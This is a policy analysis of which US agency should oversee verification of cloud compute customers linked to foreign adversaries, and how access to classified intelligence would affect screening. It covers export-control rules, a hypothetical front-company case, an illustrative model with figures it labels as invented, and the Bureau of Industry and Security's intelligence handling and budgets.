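# Access to Classified Intelligence and the Choice of a US Agency to Oversee Cloud Compute Customers

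## What would a cloud compute overseer do, and which agencies could it be?

With infrastructure as a service (IaaS), a customer rents processors, storage and networking over the internet and runs its own software on them without buying the machines. An account can cost as little as a few dollars a month, while the largest can include thousands of the specialised chips that companies use to train artificial intelligence (AI) models. Since 2021 the US government has been trying to learn more about who these customers are. Its main worry is adversary-linked customers, meaning those owned, controlled or used, openly or through a front, by a government that the United States treats as a foreign adversary.

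The usual remedy is customer verification, a duty on the provider to establish who a customer is and who owns or controls it. The overseer would be the federal agency that leads in setting and enforcing that duty. The candidates are the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), a group of offices in the Treasury Department, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). They differ in how much classified intelligence they receive and in what they could lawfully do with it. How much weight to give access to intelligence depends on how far catching adversary-linked customers relies on it, rather than on identity checks, public records and the power to act.

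### Why a foreign government would rent

Attackers can rent American servers to break into American networks. To the victim's defences, an intruder working from a rented server in Virginia looks much like any other American business. The White House addressed this problem in January 2021 with Executive Order 13984, *Taking Additional Steps to Address the National Emergency*, explaining that attackers move to replacement infrastructure and destroy the evidence, and that foreign resellers of American cloud services make it easier for them to get in and escape detection. In *Statement from National Security Advisor Robert C. O'Brien*, O'Brien (2021) called it a "longstanding, critical, security loophole".

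Another reason to rent computing power is to use chips that the customer may not buy. Since October 2022 BIS has tightened its limits on the sale of advanced chips to companies headquartered in China. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that in October 2023 BIS barred exports of those chips to third countries if they were "for an entity" headquartered in China or Macau, but did not specify whether that covered a data centre abroad that kept the chips and rented out their computing power. It also reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of AI chips, and that data centres in the region supplied computing time to China.

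Unlike a hacking group, a Chinese technology company renting chips in Malaysia in 2024 had little reason to hide its identity. The arrangement looked lawful, so the company could sign the contract in its own name. Large rentals of that kind now need a licence, which makes front companies and middlemen more attractive, so an overseer should probably expect commercial customers to become harder to identify.

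### The work itself

The most complete design for the overseer's job is a rule that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed on 29 January 2024. The bureau's *Commerce Proposes Rule to Advance U.S. National Security Interests* (2024) outlines the rule, and the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Proposes Rule to Address Challenges of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes it in detail.

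An overseer would first have to write the verification rules, which set out which companies count as providers, what they must collect and how they must check it. BIS used a broad definition that covered any product, including free trials, that supplies basic computing resources on which customers can run software they choose. Under its rule, each US provider would have to keep a customer identification programme, with the names, addresses and financial details of its foreign users, and make sure that its foreign resellers did the same. BIS estimated that the rule would directly affect about 25 core providers, or at most almost 2,000 firms including resellers. A provider whose own programme deterred abuse well enough could apply for an exemption, so the overseer would also have to judge the quality of companies' internal controls.

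The overseer would also receive reports. Providers would certify their compliance every year, and they would have to tell BIS within 15 days about any transaction in which a foreign person might train a large AI model that could help in cyberattacks. BIS could inspect a provider's programme when investigating misuse.

Deciding which customers to restrict is different work because it requires a judgement about a particular party or country. The 2021 order calls these restrictions "special measures". It allows the Secretary of Commerce to bar accounts or attach conditions to them if a foreign jurisdiction shows a pattern of abuse, or if a specific foreign person has used American IaaS for malicious cyber activity. The Secretary must make that finding in consultation with the Secretaries of State, the Treasury, Defense and Homeland Security, the Attorney General and the Director of National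 Intelligence, who coordinates the country's intelligence agencies. So the White House expected intelligence officials to have a say before Commerce restricted anyone, but the consultation requirement does not give Commerce a right to see their files.

Last, the overseer penalises providers that break the rules. The 2024 draft included civil and criminal penalties for a provider that had no identification programme, failed to file its reports or gave false information.

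### The law in December 2026

President Trump signed Executive Order 13984 on 19 January 2021, the last full day of his first term. Baker McKenzie's *US Government Issues Executive Order* summarizes it as instructing the Commerce Department to issue regulations, based mainly on identity verification, and to coordinate with other agencies on special measures. Homeland Security and the Attorney General had a smaller role, with 120 days to ask industry how the government and providers might share information (Edwards, 2021, *Executive Order Seeks to Prevent Use of IaaS Cloud Services*).

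Commerce missed the order's 180-day deadline for a proposal. It asked for preliminary comments in September 2021 and published its draft more than two years later. The draft had not become a final rule when the Biden administration left office in January 2025. That same month, President Trump revoked the 2023 executive order on AI, which was the basis for the reports about AI training. It is unclear what Commerce has since done with the rest of the draft. Unless the department has issued a final rule, the identification programmes are not binding, and the draft matters mainly as a plan.

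The order in Trump (2021) relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets a president restrict dealings with foreign parties during a declared emergency, and on a general statute for delegating presidential powers to officials. Neither statute ties the work to Commerce, so a president who preferred Treasury or Homeland Security could probably move it with another order.

The newer rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) addresses remote access by controlling where the chips go. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim final rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, covers advanced AI chips and related items (the rule uses the term "Super Intelligence"). It requires a licence to export or re-export them, or to transfer them within a foreign country, when the sender has "knowledge" that they are going to a data centre, in any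 country, that will supply a "significant volume of computing power" to or on behalf of certain companies, directly or through intermediaries. These are companies that have their headquarters, or their ultimate parent's, in Macau or a country in Country Group D:5, the list of countries under a US arms embargo, which includes China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. "Significant" means more than 12,000,000 units of aggregate total processing performance, at one data centre or across several that work as a linked whole, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A chip's score is roughly its peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of each operation. An Nvidia H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second and so scores about 15,800, which means the threshold is about 760 H100s. The Vanguard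 USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) relays a TechCrunch estimate of about 750. The rule also covers a data centre that starts serving such customers after the chips arrive. Operators who were already serving them have 90 days to obtain a licence. Systems that only recommend products or content are exempt.

The word "knowledge" makes customer verification necessary, because an exporter that wants to show it did not know must hold records of the data centre's own customer checks, including whether anyone in the listed countries directly or indirectly owns or controls those customers. Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) concludes that such checks are now "effectively mandatory", because if the data centre refuses to supply enough information, or cannot, BIS will presume that the exporter knew, unless the exporter resolves the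 doubt before shipping. BIS can also impose a licence requirement in a single case just by informing a party that particular items present an unacceptable risk, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). BIS set a precedent for requiring customer checks in January 2026, when its conditions for licensing some chip exports to China itself included a requirement that the recipient screen its customers to keep out unauthorised remote users (Federal Register, 2026).

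The November rule does not do the job that the 2024 draft described. Whether it applies depends on where a company has its headquarters and how much computing power it gets, so a hacker who rents one server is far below the threshold. It also requires an export or a transfer abroad. A chip that an American company buys and runs inside the United States involves neither, so the rule seems to give BIS little authority over rentals from domestic data centres, which were a central concern of the 2021 order.

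Lawyers also dispute how far BIS can regulate rentals under existing law. BIS used to advise that providing computing capacity as a service fell outside the export rules because the provider ships nothing to the user. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes that advice and notes that BIS had backed a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed new powers. BIS now maintains that its 2023 rule already covered such rentals, a claim that Morrison Foerster counts among the rule's "contestable assertions". If a court rejected the wider reading, BIS would keep its control over shipments but could lose much of its control over chips already installed abroad, a loss that access to intelligence would not make up for.

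### The four candidates

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, licenses exports of sensitive technology and keeps the Entity List of foreign parties to whom controlled exports need a licence. One of its offices would have run the 2024 scheme. BIS also administers the November 2026 rule, although its *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) credits the text to the Treasury Department and the National Security Council.

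Treasury would bring three offices to the role: the Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), which runs sanctions; the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), which enforces anti-money-laundering rules; and the Office of Intelligence and Analysis (OIA). FinCEN also helps write the rules that require banks to identify their customers, and those rules are an obvious model for cloud providers.

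CISA, part of the Department of Homeland Security, helps civilian federal agencies and the operators of critical infrastructure defend their networks. It works with companies mostly through advice and voluntary information sharing and has little experience punishing them.

NIST, like BIS, is part of the Commerce Department. It writes technical standards and houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests advanced AI models. Most of its guidance is voluntary, and it does not license or fine cloud providers.

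### What access to classified information means

The government classifies information at three levels, based on how much its disclosure could harm national security: Confidential (damage), Secret (serious damage) and Top Secret (exceptionally grave damage). Some intelligence is also held in compartments that protect a particular source or method, and a Top Secret clearance alone does not give access to it.

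A clearance is an official finding that a person is fit to see classified material up to a given level. Clearances are granted to individuals rather than agencies, and any of the four candidate agencies can employ staff who have them. A cleared person must also have a "need to know", which means that their official work requires the particular information. An analyst who screens cloud customers could show a need to know for a report on a front company that rents servers, but would struggle to show one for a report on submarine movements.

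The power to classify information is separate from permission to read it. The Department of Commerce's *Information Security and Classification Management* names only three officials in the department who may classify new information, one of them at BIS, and none may classify above Secret. That limit does not stop a cleared Commerce employee from reading a Top Secret report, or from summarising it in a document that keeps the original's marking. The department also warns that unclassified facts can become classified when combined. A customer file built from company registers and billing records could, in principle, become a document the overseer may not show to the provider.

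An agency that produces a classified report keeps some control over who receives it. Under Executive Order 13526, the 2009 order that governs classification, a recipient may generally pass the report to another agency whose staff have the clearance and the need to know, unless the originating agency has marked it as requiring permission for further release. The originating agency also normally decides whether to lower the classification. An overseer that holds a CIA report naming a shell company therefore cannot, on its own authority, share it with a cloud provider's compliance officer who has no clearance.

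The intelligence community (IC) consists of 18 organisations that the law or the President designates as intelligence elements. Treasury is the only one of the four candidates with its own IC member, OIA. Homeland Security has an intelligence office in the IC, but it is separate from CISA. BIS and NIST are both part of Commerce, which has no IC member.

IC membership gives an office legal authority to do intelligence work, access to the community's shared networks, and a role in deciding what collectors look for and in writing joint assessments. A non-member can request and receive reports, but it depends more on others to know what exists and think to send it. Members still can't see everything, because need-to-know rules and the originator's restrictions apply between them too. Membership also gives an office no power over private companies. OIA cannot fine a cloud provider or close a customer's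 account, so if Treasury became the overseer, an office outside the IC would have to do that part of the work.

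## At which steps of customer screening can classified information change the result?

Suppose a trading company in Singapore applies to a large American cloud provider for an account. The company sells industrial parts and has a real office and a real director, but it also buys computing time for a military research institute in China. None of its papers mention the institute.

The provider handles the application as the Commerce Department's 2024 draft would have required. A secret report on the institute could change the outcome at some steps, but not at those where nobody is looking for a link between the applicant and the institute.

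### Identity documents and lists

The provider collects the company's name, address, payment details, email addresses and telephone numbers, and the internet addresses from which it runs the account. It must then form a "reasonable belief" about the true identity of the customer and its owners, from documents or by other means. The trading company passes because its registration is genuine and its director is the person in the passport photograph. A report that the director takes orders from the institute would not change this result. Classified information could matter at this step if an applicant used a false identity that an intelligence service had already recorded, but a front company with genuine papers does not need a false identity.

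Some commenters on the department's early plans predicted that identity checks would fail because attackers are skilled enough to avoid them. They are probably right about a front like this one, although the checks still leave a record that someone can later compare with a secret report. Under the 2024 draft rule, a provider would collect the same details from American customers but would have to verify them only if a foreign owner joined the account or the customer resold it to a foreigner. An easier method is therefore to use a Delaware shell company with an American nominee as its owner, which might avoid verification altogether. Commerce could close that gap by changing the rule, without any help from intelligence agencies.

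Next the provider compares names with government lists. The draft's cost estimates assume a check against lists of known malicious cyber actors. Exporters already use the Consolidated Screening List, which combines the Commerce, State and Treasury departments' lists of restricted parties. If the institute is on the Entity List but the trading company is not, a search for the trading company finds nothing. Secret reporting can change that result only if officials who have read it put the trading company on a list before it applies. This is an efficient use of the secret because a clerk without a clearance can then act on the name at any provider in the country. But the institute can also read the list and set up another front company.

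### Ownership and control

A provider can trace ownership through company registers, commercial databases and the customer's own answers. The rule determines how far it has to go. The 2024 draft defines a beneficial owner as an individual who holds at least 25% of the customer or exercises "substantial control" over it. Five friends of the director with 20% each would fall below the 25% threshold. The institute could not be a beneficial owner because the definition covers only individuals, so the provider would have to identify the person who gives the orders. BIS expected identification, verification and record-keeping to take an employee an average of 20 minutes per customer, which is not long enough to trace a chain of holding companies across three countries.

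BIS has a different ownership test for exports, the Affiliates Rule. According to the National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule*, it extends export restrictions to any foreign company in which listed parties together own at least half, so two listed parties with stakes of 30% and 20% would bring a company under the rule. A search for listed names alone will not find such companies. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) suspends the rule until 10 January 2027. Even then, the rule will depend on ownership rather than control, so it would not automatically cover a company if the institute chose its directors but owned none of its shares.

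The November 2026 rule on remote access comes closer to addressing the problem, because the Bureau of Industry and Security expects data centres to check who controls a customer as well as who owns it. But the trading company would answer a data centre's questions by saying, truthfully, that private individuals own it.

A secret report could decide the matter at this step. An intercepted message in which an official at the institute tells the director what to rent would show who was really behind the account, and no company register would record that. These links can also leave public traces, such as a tender notice or a published paper in which an engineer names both employers. An analyst without clearance might therefore reach the same conclusion, though probably more slowly and with less confidence.

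### Payment and use

Once the account is open, the provider can usually see how many processors a customer uses, and for how long, without reading the customer's data. In this case, a dealer in industrial parts is running a thousand processors around the clock, and a third company in Hong Kong is paying the bills. Each fact could have an innocent explanation. The 2024 draft uses the term "Red Flag" for patterns that suggest malicious cyber activity, and Commerce asked for views on whether providers should have to report them. Public lists add little at this step, apart from internet addresses that security companies have published after earlier attacks.

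Secret reporting could add a good deal. An intelligence agency may know that a hacking group used one of the customer's internet addresses last month, or that the Hong Kong company also pays the institute's other suppliers. It may also know where the finished work went. The November rule requires a licence when remote access is used to train or supply AI models for entities with ties to the listed countries (Jones Day, *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power*, 2026). A provider can often recognise a training run from the number of processors and the length of the job, but it cannot see who receives the model after the customer downloads it.

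Some useful payment information is neither public nor classified. Banks file confidential reports on suspicious transactions with FinCEN, and an overseer would need legal authority rather than a top-level security clearance to read them.

### Referral and restriction

Under the draft, the Commerce Department could open an investigation itself or accept a referral from a provider or another agency. Suppose the provider refers the trading company because of its strange workload. The overseer now has the names of the company and its director, payment details and several internet addresses, and a cleared analyst can ask the intelligence agencies whether they hold anything on them. Using classified information probably takes the least work at this step, because the agencies only have to search for particular names and addresses and don't have to guess which of their reports might interest a cloud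 regulator. If they find nothing, the overseer has learned little, since a well-run front may have escaped their notice too.

If they find the intercepted message, the Secretary of Commerce could consider a special measure against the trading company. But special measures exist to stop malicious cyber activity, and a company that rents processors to model airflow over a missile has not attacked anyone's network. Commerce could therefore lack grounds to use this power even with conclusive intelligence about who the customer is.

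If the customer had carried out attacks, the Secretary would publish a determination that set out the reasonable grounds for the restriction, which would take effect 30 days later. The delay might give the customer enough time to finish the job or move it elsewhere. Slack, Duffy and colleagues note in *Commerce Department Proposes Sweeping Know Your Customer & Other Requirements* that a special measure could last up to a year, with extensions, and that a provider that failed to carry it out could face penalties. The maximum civil penalty per violation is the greater of $250,000, before adjustment for inflation, and twice the value of the transaction.

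Publishing the grounds is awkward when the only evidence is an intercepted message, but agencies can sometimes act on a secret without revealing it. Under the November rule, BIS could privately tell a supplier that it needs a licence, if the case involved advanced chips and enough computing power. An informal warning might also help. Jones Day points out that "knowledge" under the rule includes awareness of a high probability, so a chip supplier that had received a credible official warning about a data centre's customer would struggle to claim it didn't know. Sometimes the agency that intercepted the message may prefer to leave the account open and watch it.

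### A model with five factors

A simple formula gives a rough idea of how much access to intelligence adds:

**Extra customers caught = H × c × a × m × r**

H is the number of adversary-linked customers that public lists miss, and c is the share of them that the IC knows about. The variable a is the share of that knowledge that reaches the overseer, m is the share that someone can match to an account, and r is the share of those matches that the overseer can act on.

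Real values for these factors do not appear to be public, and H may be unknowable. The Commerce Department said in the 2024 draft that it could not calculate with certainty how many attacks targeted the industry. In the annual certifications it planned, providers would have reported how many foreign customers they failed to verify, but that count would have missed any front whose documents passed verification.

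The numbers below are therefore all invented. Suppose that public lists miss 80 customers and the IC knows of half of them, or 40. The overseer learns of three-quarters of those, or 30. Half of the 30 can be matched to an account, which leaves 15, and the overseer can act against two-thirds of those, or 10. The table changes one factor at a time.

| Invented case | H | c | a | m | r | Extra customers caught |
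|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 80 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 2/3 | 10 |
| Full access | 80 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 2/3 | about 13 |
| Occasional access | 80 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 2/3 | about 3 |
| Better ownership checks | 80 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.8 | 2/3 | 16 |

Because the factors multiply, improving the lowest one can raise the result the most. In the starting case, perfect matching would double the result, while perfect access would raise it by only a third. But for an agency with only occasional access, full access would quadruple the result.

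The choice of agency most directly affects a, the share of the IC's knowledge that the agency receives, because members of the IC can find more of its reporting than outsiders can. The choice also affects r, the share of matches the agency acts on, because the candidates differ in their legal powers and in their experience of using them, though the need to protect sources would limit any of them. A high value of one factor can make up for a low value of the other. For example, an agency that received a quarter of the IC's knowledge and acted on every match would catch 5 customers, the same number as an agency that received three-quarters and acted on a third of its matches.

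An overseer can raise c only by persuading the IC to collect more information on cloud customers, and that work would compete with every other demand on its collectors. Being a member of the IC helps, but new collection takes time and may find nothing.

The value of m depends mainly on what the rules require providers to record, and any of the four candidates could write those rules well or badly. BIS left national identification numbers out of its draft because it thought verifying them would be too burdensome. A secret report that identified a director only by such a number might match nothing in the provider's files. The draft would have required providers to keep identity records for two years after a customer closed or last used the account, which would not help with a report that arrived in the third year.

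Better rules would also reduce H, an effect the table leaves out. If stronger ownership checks exposed 20 of the 80 customers without classified information, 60 would remain, and intelligence would add 12 catches instead of 16. Total catches would still rise to 32 if providers turned away all 20.

### False matches

The formula counts only correct matches and leaves out customers who are wrongly flagged. If American providers have 100,000 foreign customers, of whom 100 are adversary-linked, public lists might catch 20 of those and miss the other 80, the number used in the model. Suppose a test for suspicious patterns then flags 90% of the 80, or 72, and wrongly flags 1% of the 99,900 innocent customers, or 999. Only 72 of the 1,071 flagged customers, about one in fifteen, are adversary-linked. The base rate of adversary-linked customers is so low that even a small error rate among innocent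 customers produces most of the flags. At one working day per case, reviewing the flagged files would take four or five analysts a year.

Classified files could help the overseer sort the 1,071 customers. Suppose it searches for all their names and, as in the starting case, the IC has information on half of the adversary-linked customers and the overseer can see three-quarters of that information. It would find 27 of the 72. If the search also produced wrong hits on 2% of the innocent customers, or about 20, adversary-linked customers would make up 57% of the 47 hits, compared with 7% of the full list. The overseer would find more than the 15 matches in the starting case because it begins with an account and does not have to find one. This assumes that the classified reports name the company or its director, and not just the institute.

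Officials would have to run intelligence searches on almost a thousand innocent customers to get this result. The searches would also find nothing on 45 of the 72 adversary-linked customers, so an overseer that treated an empty result as proof of innocence would let all 45 through.

Secret reports can also cause mistakes. A report may give a director's name only as Li Wei, without the characters and tones that distinguish the many people in China whose names are spelled that way in Latin letters. The draft would have required providers to offer redress to legitimate customers who failed identity verification. But a customer who loses an account because of a mistaken secret report may never learn what to correct.

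### Where the model fails

The arithmetic wrongly treats the factors as independent. Agencies guard their most sensitive reports most closely, so those reports are likely to be the last to reach an outside overseer and the hardest to act on. In the starting case, full access would tell the overseer about 10 more customers, 5 of whom it could match to accounts. If it could act on only one-third of those 5, the total would be just under 12 instead of 13.

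Enforcement also changes the number of hidden customers, because a customer that loses one account may open another under a new name. An overseer that caught the same institute five times would count five successes. If the institute needs its processors for six weeks to train a model, a restriction in the seventh week would also count as a success, even though it came too late to prevent the training.

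A more serious fault is that every customer counts equally. Perhaps 79 of the 80 rent a few servers each, and the last rents enough processors to train a model that helps design weapons. Missing that customer could do more harm than missing all 79 others. It is hard to say whether this makes access to intelligence more or less valuable. A very large customer has to negotiate a contract and deal with sales staff, so the provider has more chances to notice something wrong without classified information. But a government that wanted so much computing power for a weapons programme would probably set up a more convincing front, and intelligence agencies would have more reason to look for it. If nothing but a classified report could expose that customer, the difference between full and occasional access would matter far more than the gap of ten customers in the table.

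## How does the Bureau of Industry and Security receive and use intelligence?

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) is outside the intelligence community (IC), but some of its staff routinely read secret reports. Most of them work on exports, checking foreign buyers of American goods, usually because an exporter has applied for a licence or an agent has opened a case. Neither reason would apply to the trading company in Singapore that rents processors for a military research institute, because it imports nothing. To oversee cloud customers, BIS would have to extend its system, which is built around shipments, to cover customers who don't receive any.

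### How a report reaches BIS

The Office of Enforcement Analysis, part of BIS's Export Enforcement branch, appears to be the main recipient of intelligence. Its analysts combine intelligence with public records and confidential government data, a practice officials call all-source analysis. According to BIS's *Fiscal Year 2025 President's Budget Request* (2024), the analysts use the results to advise on licence applications, identify likely violators and support criminal and civil cases.

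The Information Triage Unit is one of the groups within Export Enforcement that deal with the intelligence agencies. *To Win the AI Race, Bolster Export Control Enforcement With Intelligence* (Chung, 2025) describes the unit's job as reviewing all-source information on foreign end users, the people and companies that ultimately use an American product. BIS also writes Bona Fides Information Reports, which assess the risk that a foreign party will misuse a product or pass it on. The unit probably helps prepare these reports, because the two tasks are so similar. If the Singapore company had ordered servers instead of renting them, a report on it might have presented its clean registration alongside the intercepted message from the institute.

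BIS also screens names by computer. It has data projects with the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, and with MITRE, a non-profit organisation that does research for the government. In its 2025 budget request, BIS sought $4 million for analytical tools, partly to run an automatic intelligence check on every foreign party to a licence application. It estimated that a typical search for companies of interest, with usable shipping data, took 59 hours and that the new tools would cut this to about two. A security clearance does not shorten the search, because the delay comes from the data and the software.

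BIS may never have received that money. It had to operate in fiscal 2025 with the same funding as the year before, according to *Export Controls* (2025), an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which examines federal agencies for Congress.

Intelligence can also reach BIS through personal contact. The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) has a non-voting seat on the committee that first hears disputes over licences, so it can raise concerns but cannot block a sale. BIS agents also work from 14 field offices of the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI), and alongside Defense and Homeland Security investigators in other cities, according to the bureau's *Fiscal Year 2026 President's Budget Request*.

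### Where BIS uses intelligence

BIS processed almost 38,000 licence applications in 2023. The Departments of Defense, Energy and State can each review them and recommend whether to approve the sale. If they disagree, the case can go up through three committees and finally to the President. A secret report about the buyer can lead to a refusal or to conditions on how the buyer uses the product.

The government also uses intelligence to decide who goes on the Entity List. An interagency group, the End-User Review Committee, adds foreign parties that it reasonably believes are acting, or might act, against US national security or foreign policy. GAO counted 465 additions in 2023, up from 185 in 2013. BIS attributes at least 465 additions in fiscal 2023 to nominations from Export Enforcement, the branch with the intelligence analysts. The number of names that rested on classified reports does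 not appear to be public. Some could have come from customs data or from the buyer's own website.

The Unverified List is for companies whose reliability BIS could not confirm through an end-use check, in which officials verify that a buyer is legitimate and is using the goods as promised. In October 2022, BIS set deadlines for foreign governments that delay these checks. If the government has not scheduled a check within 60 days, BIS nominates the company to the Unverified List, and after 120 days it nominates the company to the Entity List. BIS reports that China's commerce ministry then began scheduling many more checks, and that BIS completed 116 of them on 99 entities in fiscal 2023. BIS did not need secret intelligence to get this result, because continued delay would lead to a company's nomination to a list. A cloud overseer could try the same approach with customers who do not answer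 questions about their ownership.

Chung wants BIS to add companies to the Unverified List whenever intelligence shows that they have ties to the Chinese government. BIS now uses the list for companies it cannot verify, so his proposal would change the list's purpose and might require new rules.

A secret report can also prompt BIS to send a company a private letter saying that it needs a licence for particular items. The letter binds only that company, so another supplier could keep selling to the same buyer.

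The Office of Information and Communications Technology and Services, which reviews foreign technology in American supply chains, also uses intelligence. In January 2025, for example, BIS issued a rule from this office against certain Chinese and Russian hardware and software in internet-connected cars. The office collects intelligence from all sources, opens investigations and consults nine other agencies before it recommends a ban or conditions to the Secretary of Commerce.

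The 2024 cloud scheme belonged to this technology office, which is separate from Export Enforcement. BIS planned to give the scheme its own liaisons with the intelligence agencies and the police, and to have staff evaluate reports of cyber threats that might justify restricting a customer. That plan came closest to giving BIS a regular supply of intelligence about people who rent computing power. A year later, BIS left the scheme out of its description of the office in the 2026 request, although officials told GAO that the 2021 cloud order was still one of three they had to carry out.

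How BIS gets intelligence could depend on which cloud rule it is enforcing. The rule on remote access to chips is an export control, so the analysts in Export Enforcement would probably support it. A general duty to identify customers would probably fall to the technology office, which is newer and would have to build more of its intelligence connections itself.

### Reports that other officials could not find

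Intelligence can also get lost after it reaches BIS. Between February 2024 and June 2025, GAO studied BIS's budgets, staffing and workload, read its licence review procedures, and interviewed officials at BIS and the three reviewing departments. It then compared its findings with federal standards for sharing information and planning a workforce.

Licence information was spread over four systems. BIS processes applications in its own unclassified system and sends them to the other departments through USXPORTS, a classified system that the Defense Department runs. It keeps Bona Fides reports on a classified website and sends further material by classified email before meetings about disputed cases. Only a few people at Defense and Energy could open the website, and arranging access for others took time. BIS did not copy the reports into USXPORTS, so Energy officials did not always know that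 a report existed.

Reviewers sometimes recommended that BIS refuse a licence to get more information, without necessarily objecting to the sale. The recommendation started a formal dispute, in which everyone could see more of the information. BIS accepted that no single system held everything the reviewers needed. It told GAO that a classified portal open to all of them would help, and that adding functions to USXPORTS was up to the Defense Department. Commerce agreed with GAO's recommendation to make all the relevant information available.

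GAO's finding concerns information that BIS already had, so it is not evidence that the CIA or NSA withholds reports from BIS. It does suggest that an overseer with good sources could still miss a warning stored in its own computer systems. The website is also limited to Secret material, so a Top Secret report would have to stay elsewhere unless someone wrote a Secret version. A cloud overseer would have a similar problem because it would need to compare classified reports with customer records that providers keep on unclassified systems.

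The audit also reported that funded positions at BIS rose from 403 to 585 between fiscal 2013 and fiscal 2024, and that 104 of the 182 new positions went to the technology office. About one in six of that office's positions was vacant at the end of the period. The licensing branch gained one position, although the number of applications it processed rose by 53% between 2013 and 2023.

BIS had no long-term workforce plan. It last made one in 2016 and seems to have stopped using it soon afterwards. Officials told GAO that unpredictable budgets discouraged them from planning more than a year ahead. Commerce hired a contractor to estimate what the technology office needed, but the estimate left out licensing and export enforcement. Without a plan, it is hard to say how many more analysts BIS would need if it also had to screen cloud customers.

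### Does BIS get enough intelligence?

Chung, a former US intelligence officer, says the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) receives intelligence through "an ad hoc system of one-off intelligence products" that arrive in emails, briefing books and calls, along with assessments of violations that have already happened. BIS and intelligence agency staff work together on particular cases, but he considers these efforts temporary and fragmented. He argues that BIS needs more secure rooms and classified workstations, and a small group of intelligence officers working inside it.

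Chung also blames the intelligence agencies. They are not allowed to spy for the benefit of American companies, and he thinks uncertainty about what that ban covers makes them slow to assign people to export enforcement. If he is right, some of the reports BIS lacks may not exist, and BIS would not get them just by joining the IC.

Chung gives no figures for how many reports BIS receives, how late they come or how many cases it has missed. His account rests mainly on experience, and BIS describes a more regular process in its budget requests. If fully working, an automatic check of every foreign party on a licence application would be a routine source of intelligence rather than a one-off product. The two descriptions could both be true, because BIS may routinely search for names that exporters give it while the intelligence agencies only occasionally tell it about names it has never heard.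 An overseer looking for front companies would need both routine searches and unprompted warnings, and the warnings are harder to arrange.

BIS's own documents support Chung more clearly on secure space. In March 2024, BIS proposed cutting $9 million from the technology office. Part of the saving would come from a planned sensitive compartmented information facility, a room where staff can read and discuss closely held intelligence without outsiders seeing or hearing it. BIS predicted that the office's reviews would take longer because staff would have to share classified space and would have less help from contractors.

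BIS was defending the cut, so it had little reason to exaggerate the delay. But the $9 million also included contracts for analysis, and the total doesn't show how much of the delay would come from the missing room. BIS also promised to look for secure space elsewhere in the department, and it is unclear whether it later built the facility. The shortage is more relevant to cloud oversight because the cut affected the office that would have run the 2024 cloud scheme, while Chung is writing about export enforcement.

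For fiscal 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) requested the largest funding increase in its history, almost all of it for enforcement agents and officers abroad, with a smaller sum for engineers. It did not list secure space among the increases. The money for new agents might include some classified workstations, but BIS did not say so.

| Branch of BIS | Positions in 2013 | Positions in 2024 | Requested for 2026 |
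|---|---|---|---|
| Export Enforcement | 171 | 247 | 473 |
| Export Administration, which handles licences | 217 | 218 | 237 |
| Management, including the technology office | 15 | 120 | 120 |
| Total | 403 | 585 | 830 |

BIS had asked for $303 million, but Congress approved $235 million, according to *BIS Budget Request (FY2027)* (Torres, 2026). The enforcement branch ended up with 299 positions.

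For fiscal 2027, BIS asked for $450 million and 1,077 positions. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Looks to Significantly Expand Enforcement in FY 2027* reports that the request included 290 more agents and 57 positions to generate leads and prosecute cases. According to Mondaq's *More Guards, No Guides*, the 57 would be analysts in the Office of Enforcement Analysis. If so, BIS would add staff who handle intelligence, but about five times as many agents.

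The technology office would not grow. Kessler (2026), the head of BIS, told Congress in *FY27 BIS Budget* that the office was busy with the rule on connected cars and that he expected its workload to remain steady. He said BIS would consider rules for other sectors later. A large new cloud programme does not fit easily with that forecast. He also did not mention secure space in his prepared testimony.

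Kessler did say that enforcement officials have more cases and leads than they can handle. In its 2026 request, BIS put the average at 23 cases per field agent, compared with 6 to 10 for FBI and Homeland Security agents who do similar work. An agent with that many cases may have little time to pursue another classified tip, even a good one. Hiring agents could therefore be a reasonable near-term choice, because it would let BIS use more of the information it already has.

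The way Commerce justifies the Bureau's budget may favour cases that produce fines. Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* (2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Congress that new agents would pay for themselves through fines. Investigating a wealthy American exporter can bring in a large fine, while closing a foreign front company's account before the company does any damage probably brings in nothing.

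### What BIS can do for the intelligence agencies

BIS has police powers that an office of analysts lacks. Its special agents are criminal investigators who can run undercover operations, and the bureau can detain shipments, impose civil penalties and deny companies the right to export. It also inspects foreign companies, and in fiscal 2023 it carried out 1,509 end-use checks worldwide. The government can get information from these checks that no other agency has collected.

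In March 2005, the presidential commission on intelligence about weapons of mass destruction wrote that BIS's law-enforcement powers "could be of great use to the Intelligence Community". It also valued the bureau's inspections, licence conditions and good relations with industry as sources of intelligence. This praise concerned what BIS could give the intelligence agencies, and doesn't show that BIS received enough intelligence in return. The report is also more than twenty years old and predates the technology office. Still, the agencies have a reason to cooperate with an organisation that can offer them something, and records of who rents American processors would probably interest them a great deal.

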